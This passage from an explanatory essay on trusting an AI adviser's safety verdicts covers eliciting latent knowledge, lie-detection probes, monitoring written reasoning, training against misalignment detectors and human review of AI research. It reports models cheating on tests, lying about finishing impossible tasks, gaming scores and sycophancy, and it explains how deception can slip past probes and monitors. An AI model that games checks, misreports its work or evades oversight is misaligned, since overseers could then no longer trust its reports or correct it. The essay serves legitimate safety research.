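The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's calculations and answers questions in plain language. People would train it on cases they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers with the camera only in obvious ways. Then they would ask it about the complicated cases.

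Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports where it is. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan, and gives that as its answer. The people who label the training cases are always right about them, so the two reporters give identical answers in training. Their answers differ only after a theft skilful enough to fool a person, when the translator reports that the diamond is in the thief's bag and the simulator reports that it is safe.

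Training might even favour the simulator. If people mislabel five of 1,000 training cases, the simulator can reproduce all five mistakes and score 1,000, while the translator answers those five cases correctly and scores 995.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation would be the most natural thing to learn, since the predictor has already interpreted the scene, and they do not claim that training would usually produce a simulator. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any training strategy for which somebody can describe a plausible failure. Engineers usually set a much lower standard. Someone who trusts an adviser on its record is in effect betting that the worst case will not happen.

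Later proposals look for signs of the simulator inside the reporter. A simulator has to do much of the reasoning that a person would do, so one idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and to distrust the reporter if that model succeeds. However, a translator also has to know something about how people think to answer in their terms, so it might look suspicious too.

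The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a less demanding approach. The forecast footage is ordinarily coherent because the world is, but after tampering it is coherent because somebody designed a convincing fiction. If developers could detect that an unusual mechanism had produced a good-looking forecast, they could reject the plan without translating the predictor's knowledge into words. Similarly, the safety team would learn that its adviser had reached "yes" in an unusual way, but not what was unusual about it.

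### How a probe works

The most common tool for looking inside a language model is a *probe*. As a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations, which it updates at every layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, mainly studied a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. To build a probe for truth, they gave the model statements that they knew to be true or false and recorded its activations at the last token. They then trained a simple classifier to give each of the 4,096 numbers a weight. For a new statement, the probe's estimate of the probability that it is true is

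*p* = σ(*w* · *h*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, minus their averages over the training statements, and *w* is the list of weights. The product *w* · *h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 3 gives about 95%. Without understanding the model's calculations, the safety team could train a probe on statements about the 500 old studies, then apply it to the statement that the new model is safe.

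Probes have an advantage when a lie and an honest answer use the same words. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that claimed not to know the answers to hazardous questions. In 190 cases one model gave exactly the same reply, "I do not know the answer," so somebody who saw only the replies could do no better than guess which were lies. The model was lying in 78 of these cases, where it had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and was honest in the other 112.

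To tell lies from honest denials, Al Zami and colleagues compared 60 questions that the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's replies to both sets and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This difference separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models they tested and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. It may partly reflect the questions themselves, since a program given only the text could sort the two sets with 95% accuracy.

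### Tests on harder and different questions

A probe is useful to the team only if it still works on questions unlike the ones used to train it. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that nearly always ranks false statements above true ones scores near 0.

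Poulis and colleagues made the questions harder while keeping the subject the same. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts when it read the middle layers or later. In some early layers, it got almost all the negated statements wrong. It also did much worse when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model did contain the information, but the first probe had learned the wrong weights for finding it. Similarly, probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

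These were small models, and the harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the probes. Low scores could also mean that a model did not know the answer, because the experiment compared the probe with the facts and did not check what the model would say. Still, the result is discouraging for the safety team, because its question requires combining the results of many experiments and so resembles the counting task more than the one about Paris.

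*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers evidence on the other side. It tested probes on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Probes trained on simple facts generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself, so a probe trained on easy examples doesn't always fail on a harder test.

A probe can also fail because the model has a different reason for saying something false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Of the behaviours tested, sycophancy is the closest to human simulation. The failure was worse in chat models than in the base models they are made from, which suggests that the later training changed how the models represent sycophantic answers.

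von Klinski and colleagues investigated what existing probes had really learned. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which played either an ordinary assistant or a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes seemed to do well on one of these models, with scores between 0.86 and 0.94. But the instructions gave the answer away, because every false statement came after an instruction to play such a character. When the researchers put the true and false answers after the same instruction, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44.

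One reason was that the probes failed to distinguish truthfulness from instruction-following. In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". All but one of the existing probes tended to rank "[11]" as more truthful, and the exception ranked truth and falsehood the wrong way round in most other cases.

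This kind of fault may be fixable. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on cases where the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 0.98 on the role-playing answers even when true and false ones followed the same instruction. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also attributes probes' fragility to narrow training data, and reports scores of about 0.98 on unfamiliar writing styles after training on varied styles. But researchers can correct for a confusion between truth and some other property only after someone has thought of it. On another model, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests but 0.17 on the role-playing answers, and nobody knows what it was detecting instead of truth.

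The hardest test so far uses models that learned to lie in training, which are closer to a scheming adviser. For *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 such models. One assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine endings when it translates her sentences into French, but says it has no idea of her gender if she asks. Three detectors, two of them probes, had a typical accuracy of 81% to 85% when the original models lied because a prompt told them to. Their accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% on the trained liars, where guessing would score 50%.

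Detecting lies is even harder when false alarms must be rare. When Al Zami and colleagues set their six detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. If an adviser gave 1,000 answers and ten were lies, such a detector would, on average, raise about ten false alarms and catch fewer than five lies.

A simple way to catch a model's lies can be to ask the same model whether its previous answer was deceptive. This worked well in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which tested models on subjects they had learned to suppress. Probes were also effective, and faster. A lying model will therefore sometimes reveal its lie when asked, though the researchers could not assume that a scheming model would do the same.

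### Reading the adviser's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easier to use than a list of activations because a person or another AI can read it. *Monitorability* is how far a reader can tell from this reasoning what a model is really doing. In the experiment by Cooney and colleagues, an AI judge that read the reasoning reached 82% accuracy on the trained liars, far better than the probes. For instance, the model that denied knowing the user's gender wrote in its reasoning that she was female and that it should deny knowing this.

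But the judge had an unfair advantage because, as the researchers point out, the only lying models they kept were ones whose hidden beliefs appeared in their reasoning. The judge would have found no such evidence in a model that lied without writing out its reasoning.

Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that an adviser is untrustworthy than that it is trustworthy. If the adviser writes that the team will never notice the problem with the test file, the team has important evidence that it can quote to anyone. But even twenty pages of careful analysis may leave out what determined the adviser's answer. Developers can also train on the reasoning, and an adviser that learned to write reasoning people like would bring back the original problem.

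### A detector needs a record of its own

Critics of this view ask how the team would know that its probe works. The team would have to test the probe on statements whose truth it already knows, so the probe's record, much like the adviser's, would come from checkable questions. The same doubt would remain about whether that record is relevant to the release decision.

The problem of the translator and the simulator also applies to probes. On the statements used to train a probe, what is true and what people believe to be true are the same. If the adviser represents both, training does not favor a probe that detects truth over one that detects what people believe. A probe that detects belief would pass every test the team could set, but it would also confirm a false answer from the adviser whenever that answer had fooled everyone.

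Lie detectors are also hard to test. Researchers need a model that believes something other than what it says, but showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection, as Cooney and colleagues note. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They still think it plausible that a detector could be useful as one of many tools for auditing a model, even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying.

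Supporters of looking inside can accept most of this and reply that a probe doesn't have to be better than a behavioural test to be useful, because it may be enough that it fails for different reasons. An adviser can pass the 500 questions by answering them well, but good answers alone will not get it past a probe that works. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth will make mistakes, but there is no particular reason to expect them on the same answers that fool a human reader. If the two kinds of error are independent, each check adds something to the other. The reply fails for a probe that has learned to detect what people believe, since it would make the same mistakes as the people it was supposed to help.

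Even a good detector might not persuade people who don't already trust it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will want to see a model do something plainly bad before they take expensive action. A company might shelve a model that had sabotaged an experiment, but probably not one that had scored 0.9 on a probe. On this account, internal evidence is more useful for explaining why an action was bad and for studying how to prevent such behaviour.

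### Selecting with a detector or training against it

Suppose a detector suggests that the adviser is deceiving the team. The adviser's developers could keep training it, penalizing it each time the detector fires, until the detector stops firing. Or they could discard the adviser and train another by a different method. Many researchers fear that the penalty would mainly teach the adviser to deceive without setting off the detector.

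The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Misaligned models are nine times as common, so equal numbers of each pass, and a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. But if developers also penalise failure during training, and a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass, almost every misaligned model will end up passing, and the chance stays at about 10%.

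The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a single sentence. Asking strangers in the street will probably find a French speaker, but announcing the sentence on a poster with a large reward will find people who have looked up the translation.

How much safer selection is depends on how common aligned models are and how much more likely they are to pass. If only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is just twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The example also assumes that training methods succeed or fail independently. But the same few people may have thought of all the methods, and if the first nine fail, the tenth probably has the same flaw. Some researchers also regard selection as a slower form of the same pressure, because developers who keep trying until something passes may find a model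 that passes for the wrong reason. The arithmetic partly allows for this, since half of the models that pass in the first example are misaligned.

A reply called *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that selection isn't always better. The odds that a model is aligned, once it has passed, are

odds after passing = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

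In the first example, the odds that a model that passes is aligned are 9 × 1/9 = 1. Training against the detector might make the test worthless, reducing the ratio of pass rates from 9 to 1. But if it also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the odds would improve to 1.5. This could happen if developers used the detector early in training, while the model was too weak to fake a pass and its values were still forming. Selection also costs more than training against the detector. Only 18% of the models in the example would pass, so developers would need five or six training runs on average, at $10 billion each in the reply's hypothetical.

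The reply shows only that training against a detector could work. Developers might also be unable to tell whether they had removed the deception or only the signal that reveals it. Researchers could test this by training a model against one detector and checking whether several others still catch its remaining misbehaviour. Until such results are available, the safety team should at least ask which detectors the adviser's developers used in training, and give little weight to a clean result from those.

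### Whether trust requires understanding

A perfect lie detector would show only that the adviser believes its verdict, which could still be wrong. Some internalists want the team to have more than an instrument reading. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people have knowledge in the full sense only if they grasp the basis on which a claim counts as true, and that when they cannot, they have a duty to keep assessing how reliable their sources are. On this account, a reliable source can give people information but not knowledge. Hila worries that people who can get correct answers without understanding them will gradually stop trying to understand, and will become worse at their jobs and as citizens.

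This demand is stronger than what most safety researchers want from looking inside a model. A probe reading gives the team no more understanding of why the new model is safe than the adviser's record did. To meet the demand, the adviser would have to explain its verdict in a way the team could follow.

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, reply that this may be impossible even if both sides are honest, rational and motivated, and communicate perfectly. They treat explanation as a search. The explainer knows *N* concepts, including the one to be explained, and shares *K* of them with the listener. To explain a new idea, the explainer must find a shared concept from which to build a path to it. In their simplest model, the average number of attempts is

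*N*/(*K* + 1)

If the adviser has 1,000 concepts and shares 99 with the team, it needs ten attempts on average to find one they share. If it shares only nine, it needs 100. Neither side knows in advance how many they share, and each failed attempt is a reason to think they share fewer than they had hoped. At some point they reasonably decide that another attempt isn't worth the effort, even though there may be a shared concept they haven't found.

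The model has the explainer search more or less blindly, which is pessimistic, because good teachers start with some idea of what their pupils know. But it is too optimistic in assuming that the listener will accept any chain of reasoning, however long, that starts from something familiar. The model shows that an explanation can take longer than the time available, which is a serious problem for a team with a release next month. An internalist can agree, however, and say that the team then does not know whether the new AI model is safe.

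Truong and colleagues also think trust is worse than explanation. People who accept an answer on trust cannot adapt it to a new case or pass it on properly. They worry more that language models are good at producing explanations that sound right but are wrong. A team satisfied by several of these might stop asking for real explanations.

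## The view that approval cannot justify trust where judgement is systematically wrong

The fifth view is that where people's judgement is systematically wrong, their approval is no reason to trust an answer. An explanation that satisfies the safety team is good evidence only if a wrong explanation would probably have left the team unsatisfied. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on some of the most important questions in AI safety, wrong explanations could satisfy the team as well as correct ones.

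Suppose that half of all safety assessments are sound, and that reviewers approve 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. An approved assessment then has a 76% chance of being sound. If the reviewers instead approve 90% of the unsound ones, that chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% chance before review. In both cases, the reviewers could be experienced, honest and unanimous.

### Failure without a schemer

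Bowkis and colleagues criticise the form of stepwise vetting in which each AI agent supplies the evidence that the next one is safe. Agents and people together estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer uses that agent to help assess the one after it. People do less of the work at each step.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything, the plan could leave the developer confident in an assessment that is catastrophically wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agent could be scheming and sabotage the research, or people could fail to find a way to make the next agent safe, though they would then at least know that they had failed.

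The argument begins by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has correctly done a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but may disagree about a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a research paper implies. Problems arise with fuzzy tasks on which people tend to make the same mistakes. Fuzziness alone does no harm, since people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like.

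Safety research depends on many such tasks. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can train it, test it on a benchmark, and try again, but those studying whether it will do serious harm have to use stand-ins for that harm and judge how much these reveal. Even work that looks well defined involves judgements of this kind. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to set up, and how to interpret what the model does.

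Human judgement has often been wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous ether, although they had little evidence for it. Physicists corrected this mistake because Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment counted against the ether and Einstein explained light without it in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In AI safety, people may discover that an assessment was mistaken only when the disaster it was meant to prevent happens.

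Training the agents on human feedback would not solve the problem, because agents that learn from flawed judgements learn the flaws too. Critics of stepwise vetting make the same "garbage in, garbage out" objection.

The ether example shows that a whole profession can be wrong for decades, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The argument holds even if such errors are rare, because a developer that repeats the process for every new model could cause harm by making a single confident mistake about a dangerous model.

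### Wrong results and wrong totals

A single wrong result can make a safety assessment wrong. For example, an agent might test a model, find that it tells the truth, and conclude that it is honest, when the model had recognised the test. If human reviewers tend to make the same inference, they will approve the result. The damage could spread once agents design the measures that other agents try to improve, because a flaw in a measure affects all the research that relies on it.

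An assessment can also be wrong when every result in it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers were independent and each halved the odds of scheming, together they would reduce the odds about a thousandfold. But all ten may assume the same theory of why language models behave as they do. If that theory has a one in ten chance of being false, nearly all the remaining risk comes from that chance, and an eleventh paper with the same assumption would not reduce it.

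Some of these connections are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique. A reviewer who compared the papers two at a time would miss others. For example, if someone tosses two coins, there are three facts to record: the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but knowing two determines the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

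The team could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers and combine only those. The team would then have fewer connections to consider, but it would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues think safety engineers' methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another may help.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to catch

Human researchers also make both kinds of mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that AI agents' mistakes will be harder for people to catch.

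Optimisation pressure is probably the most important cause of systematic error in judgement. Developers train agents to produce work that human judges like, so the agents stop making the mistakes that judges notice. If reviewers always check the statistics but seldom ask what a test counts as a refusal, the agents will learn to get the statistics right, and the remaining errors will be in what they counted as refusals.

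Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py". A file is easy to rename, but models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues. A model might therefore recognise from a question's style that another AI wrote it, and conclude that it is probably being tested. Reviewers would see nothing wrong with the same question.

The agents are also likely to make similar mistakes because they share weights, training data and training methods, whereas a thousand human researchers would have had different teachers. If the program that scores the agents' work in training gives too much credit to confident conclusions, all of them will learn to overstate their conclusions.

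The amount of research makes this worse. An assessment based on 40 results contains 780 pairs that might depend on each other, while one based on 4,000 results contains about eight million. Reviewers will also be more rushed.

Finally, an agent may use an argument that nobody can follow. For example, it may have learned from a vast number of training runs that a pattern matching no human concept predicts dangerous behaviour. Reviewers who suspected a mistake would have no way to look for it.

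These reasons to expect a difference are not measurements of one. Bowkis and colleagues do cite evidence that current models misrepresent their work, especially when the work is hard. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

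When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 not to cheat, its cheating rate fell to 12.5%, whereas the same instruction had reduced the previous version's rate only from 45% to 37.5%. But newer models do not always behave better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the strongest version did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

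The testers knew which tasks were impossible, so they could recognise false claims to have completed them. The safety team has no such advantage when its adviser claims that thousands of pages of experiments show that a model is safe. The figures are therefore evidence that agents will present bad work as good, but they don't measure how often people would miss it on harder questions.

### Judges who expect the system to be right

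The experiments by Recchia and colleagues come closer to the team's position, because the participants knew that the model they were judging was usually right. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on three of the four. Participants gave an answer, talked to the model, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%.

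Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall. Reading the opposing argument seems to have made them less inclined to accept the model's answer.

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Somebody who accepted all of the model's answers would have scored 75%.

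The researchers offered a second wave of participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but people still became more confident in wrong answers as they researched. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. But if an answer contains nine true claims and one false claim that makes the whole answer wrong, a person who checks three claims at random has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong.

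Another ten people did the research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. With so few people this could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if seeing the model's answers pulled everyone's score towards the model's own accuracy, helping weak judges and holding back strong ones.

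A more encouraging experiment from 2022 found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse if they questioned the model for more than one turn. The successful participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. That strategy will help less as models become able to answer nearly every question their users can.

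Hiding the system's answer from the judge may not prevent this bias, because she can often guess the answer. For example, a team deciding whether its adviser is honest already knows that the adviser will claim to be honest.

A judge who knows that the system is more capable than she is faces a more basic problem. By the track-record argument for preemptionism, she should ignore her own doubts if she wants to be right as often as possible, but then her approval adds nothing to the system's answer. A review is worth having only if it does better than deference on the questions where the system is wrong, and the participants with arguments for both sides managed that only to some extent.

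### Convincing people and being right

A capable system may also be unusually good at winning approval. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

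The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, they still moved opinion about four points less than the AI did.

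The debaters' disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinion moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

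That result matters most for the safety team because it suggests that people responded more to the quantity of information than to its truth. They were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

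In the fourth experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did, relative to the control group. But five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers could detect no effect on new donations. Even a short-lived effect could mislead the safety team, though, if it lasted until the team approved the release.

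Unlike these participants, the team has expertise and more than 15 minutes, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic. The team's adviser also may not be trying to persuade anyone, although training on human approval would reward it for doing so. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, so knowing that the adviser is an AI may not protect the team.

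The team could at least limit how much its adviser writes at a time. Bad arguments would then be less overwhelming, but the team would be no better at recognising them.

### Starting with results that people can test

Bowkis and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI agents could do this research. Developers might train agents on easier tasks and rely on the ability carrying over to harder ones, or use methods such as debate to divide a hard question into easier ones. But some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, would still require judgement. People would also have to combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods do not deal properly with answers whose uncertainties are connected.

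In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay that helped inspire the plan the critics object to, Joe Carlsmith suggests starting with experimental research, because people can test its results. Agents could run many experiments on how training changes a model's behaviour and on which oversight methods catch mistakes. The findings would then help people judge the more conceptual research that nobody can test directly.

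Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide the best evidence so far that agents can do the first part. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results.

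The agents tried to improve the model on three to five benchmarks for each fault. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half of the gap. The researchers combined these shares using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

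The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a further benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They worked for almost every fault in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

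Chen and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as fair. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The comparison still shows that agents can produce useful methods very cheaply when there is a way to measure their success.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts. However, the program that confirmed suspected cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the kinds of cheating that model tends to miss.

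Another experiment resembles a step in a chain of vetting. A slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten faults together. The improved model scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, while the version Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same test, and the early version had already received some safety training.

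### What benchmarks leave undecided

Sceptics can accept all these results and say that people had already done the hard part, which was deciding that the benchmarks measured deception, that the ten faults were the right ones to study, and that a model without them would be safer in use. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods did not work on other tests of the same fault. Their success therefore depended on people choosing a good variety of benchmarks, and no benchmark can show whether they chose well.

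Chen and colleagues largely agree. They chose faults with existing measures partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, and they say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so an agent has no score to improve. They suggest training a model to predict such faults from the history of earlier models, but that would work only if new faults resemble old ones.

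The safety team could use such agents to fix every fault it knows how to measure. The team would then have a better model and better evidence, but would still have to decide whether the evidence was enough. Optimising against these measures could make that decision harder, much as training against a detector can make a clean result less informative.

Carlsmith's defenders can reasonably reply that people can study judgement by experiment too. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose having one group use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, while another group tries to find them with AI help. They also propose giving agents the notes and code from finished projects, to see whether the agents reach conclusions that people have already confirmed. Experiments like these could show which kinds of mistake reviewers miss. The disagreement is then about whether planted mistakes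 are similar enough to those nobody has thought of.

Agents have done less well on research without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents based on the same Claude model investigated the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

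Two papers are too few to establish how good such agents are, but the contrast with the benchmark study fits the sceptics' view that doing experiments is easier to automate than deciding what they mean. It also counts slightly against their pessimism about reviewers, since these reviewers did not approve the work merely because it looked finished. However, they were unusually well placed to judge because they had already worked on the same questions, whereas the safety team will not have done its adviser's research before reading it.

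### Testing whether people understand what they approve

If approval can be empty, a developer needs a way to check whether its own staff's approval is. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors question researchers about work they have approved, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. These audits would examine what people understand, whereas existing audits mostly examine AI systems, documents and procedures.

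Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data on code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the middle of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for code with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for code with traces of it. Reviewers seem to be paying less attention to each line, although fewer comments might also mean that the code had improved, and leading AI companies may work differently.

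In an audit, the auditors would choose a piece of research, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice so that they could not cram. The meeting might last 90 minutes. The researchers could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the design, the code and the decisions behind them, at least one person would need to show a thorough understanding. If the team failed, the release of anything that depended on the work would pause until they fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole department could lose its permission to release anything.

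The auditors would need to examine only a random sample of projects. If staff did not properly understand a quarter of their projects, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. If they did not properly understand 5%, the same chance would take 90 audits.

The proposal addresses the volume of AI research directly, and it could catch a safety team that approved its adviser's report after reading only the summary. But it is limited by what it requires. Bodkin and colleagues ask for deep understanding of how researchers designed and carried out the work, but only "good familiarity" with its findings and the analysis of its results. They reasonably do not ask anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already understands, since nobody could pass a stricter test. However, Bowkis and colleagues expect the most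 dangerous mistakes to be in judging what results mean.

People can also fully understand a mistaken argument. A nineteenth-century physicist could have passed a rigorous oral examination on the ether, given by examiners who believed in it too. Passing an audit would show that somebody had thought about the work, which is necessary for approval to mean anything, but it would not show that the conclusion was right.

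Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading standards are untested and want to try the audits at a leading AI company, at first without binding consequences. The trial could include research in which the organisers have hidden errors, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for studying reviewers. The company would then learn how often people who fully understood a piece of work still approved a mistake in it.

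## Is it circular to establish reliability this way?

People who hide errors in research papers to test reviewers know where the errors are, but the safety team usually doesn't know which of its adviser's answers are wrong. If the team is short of time, it may let the adviser, or another system that depends on the adviser, grade the answers. Philosophers have studied this kind of shortcut mainly through an example about a car.

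### The fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel introduced the example in 2000, and Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads it over ten days. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. She can't see into the tank or remember when she last filled it. On the first day she sees that the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she concludes in the same way that it was right again. After ten days the gauge has, by her count, a perfect record, and she infers that it is reliable.

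Most philosophers agree that she has learned nothing about the gauge, because she never compared it with anything else. The safety team would be doing the same if it believed each of its adviser's 500 answers, then marked each one correct because it matched what the team now believed. It would report a score of 500, even though the adviser got 25 wrong.

Roxanne's mistake is hard to locate. Looking at a dial is a good way to learn what it reads. If the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, the gauge is right, and a long run of successes is normally good evidence of reliability. The suspicious step is her belief about the tank. But according to process reliabilism, the beliefs she forms by reading the gauge are justified because the gauge is in fact reliable. Her conclusion that it is reliable then seems to be justified too. Vogel took this as a reason to reject reliabilism.

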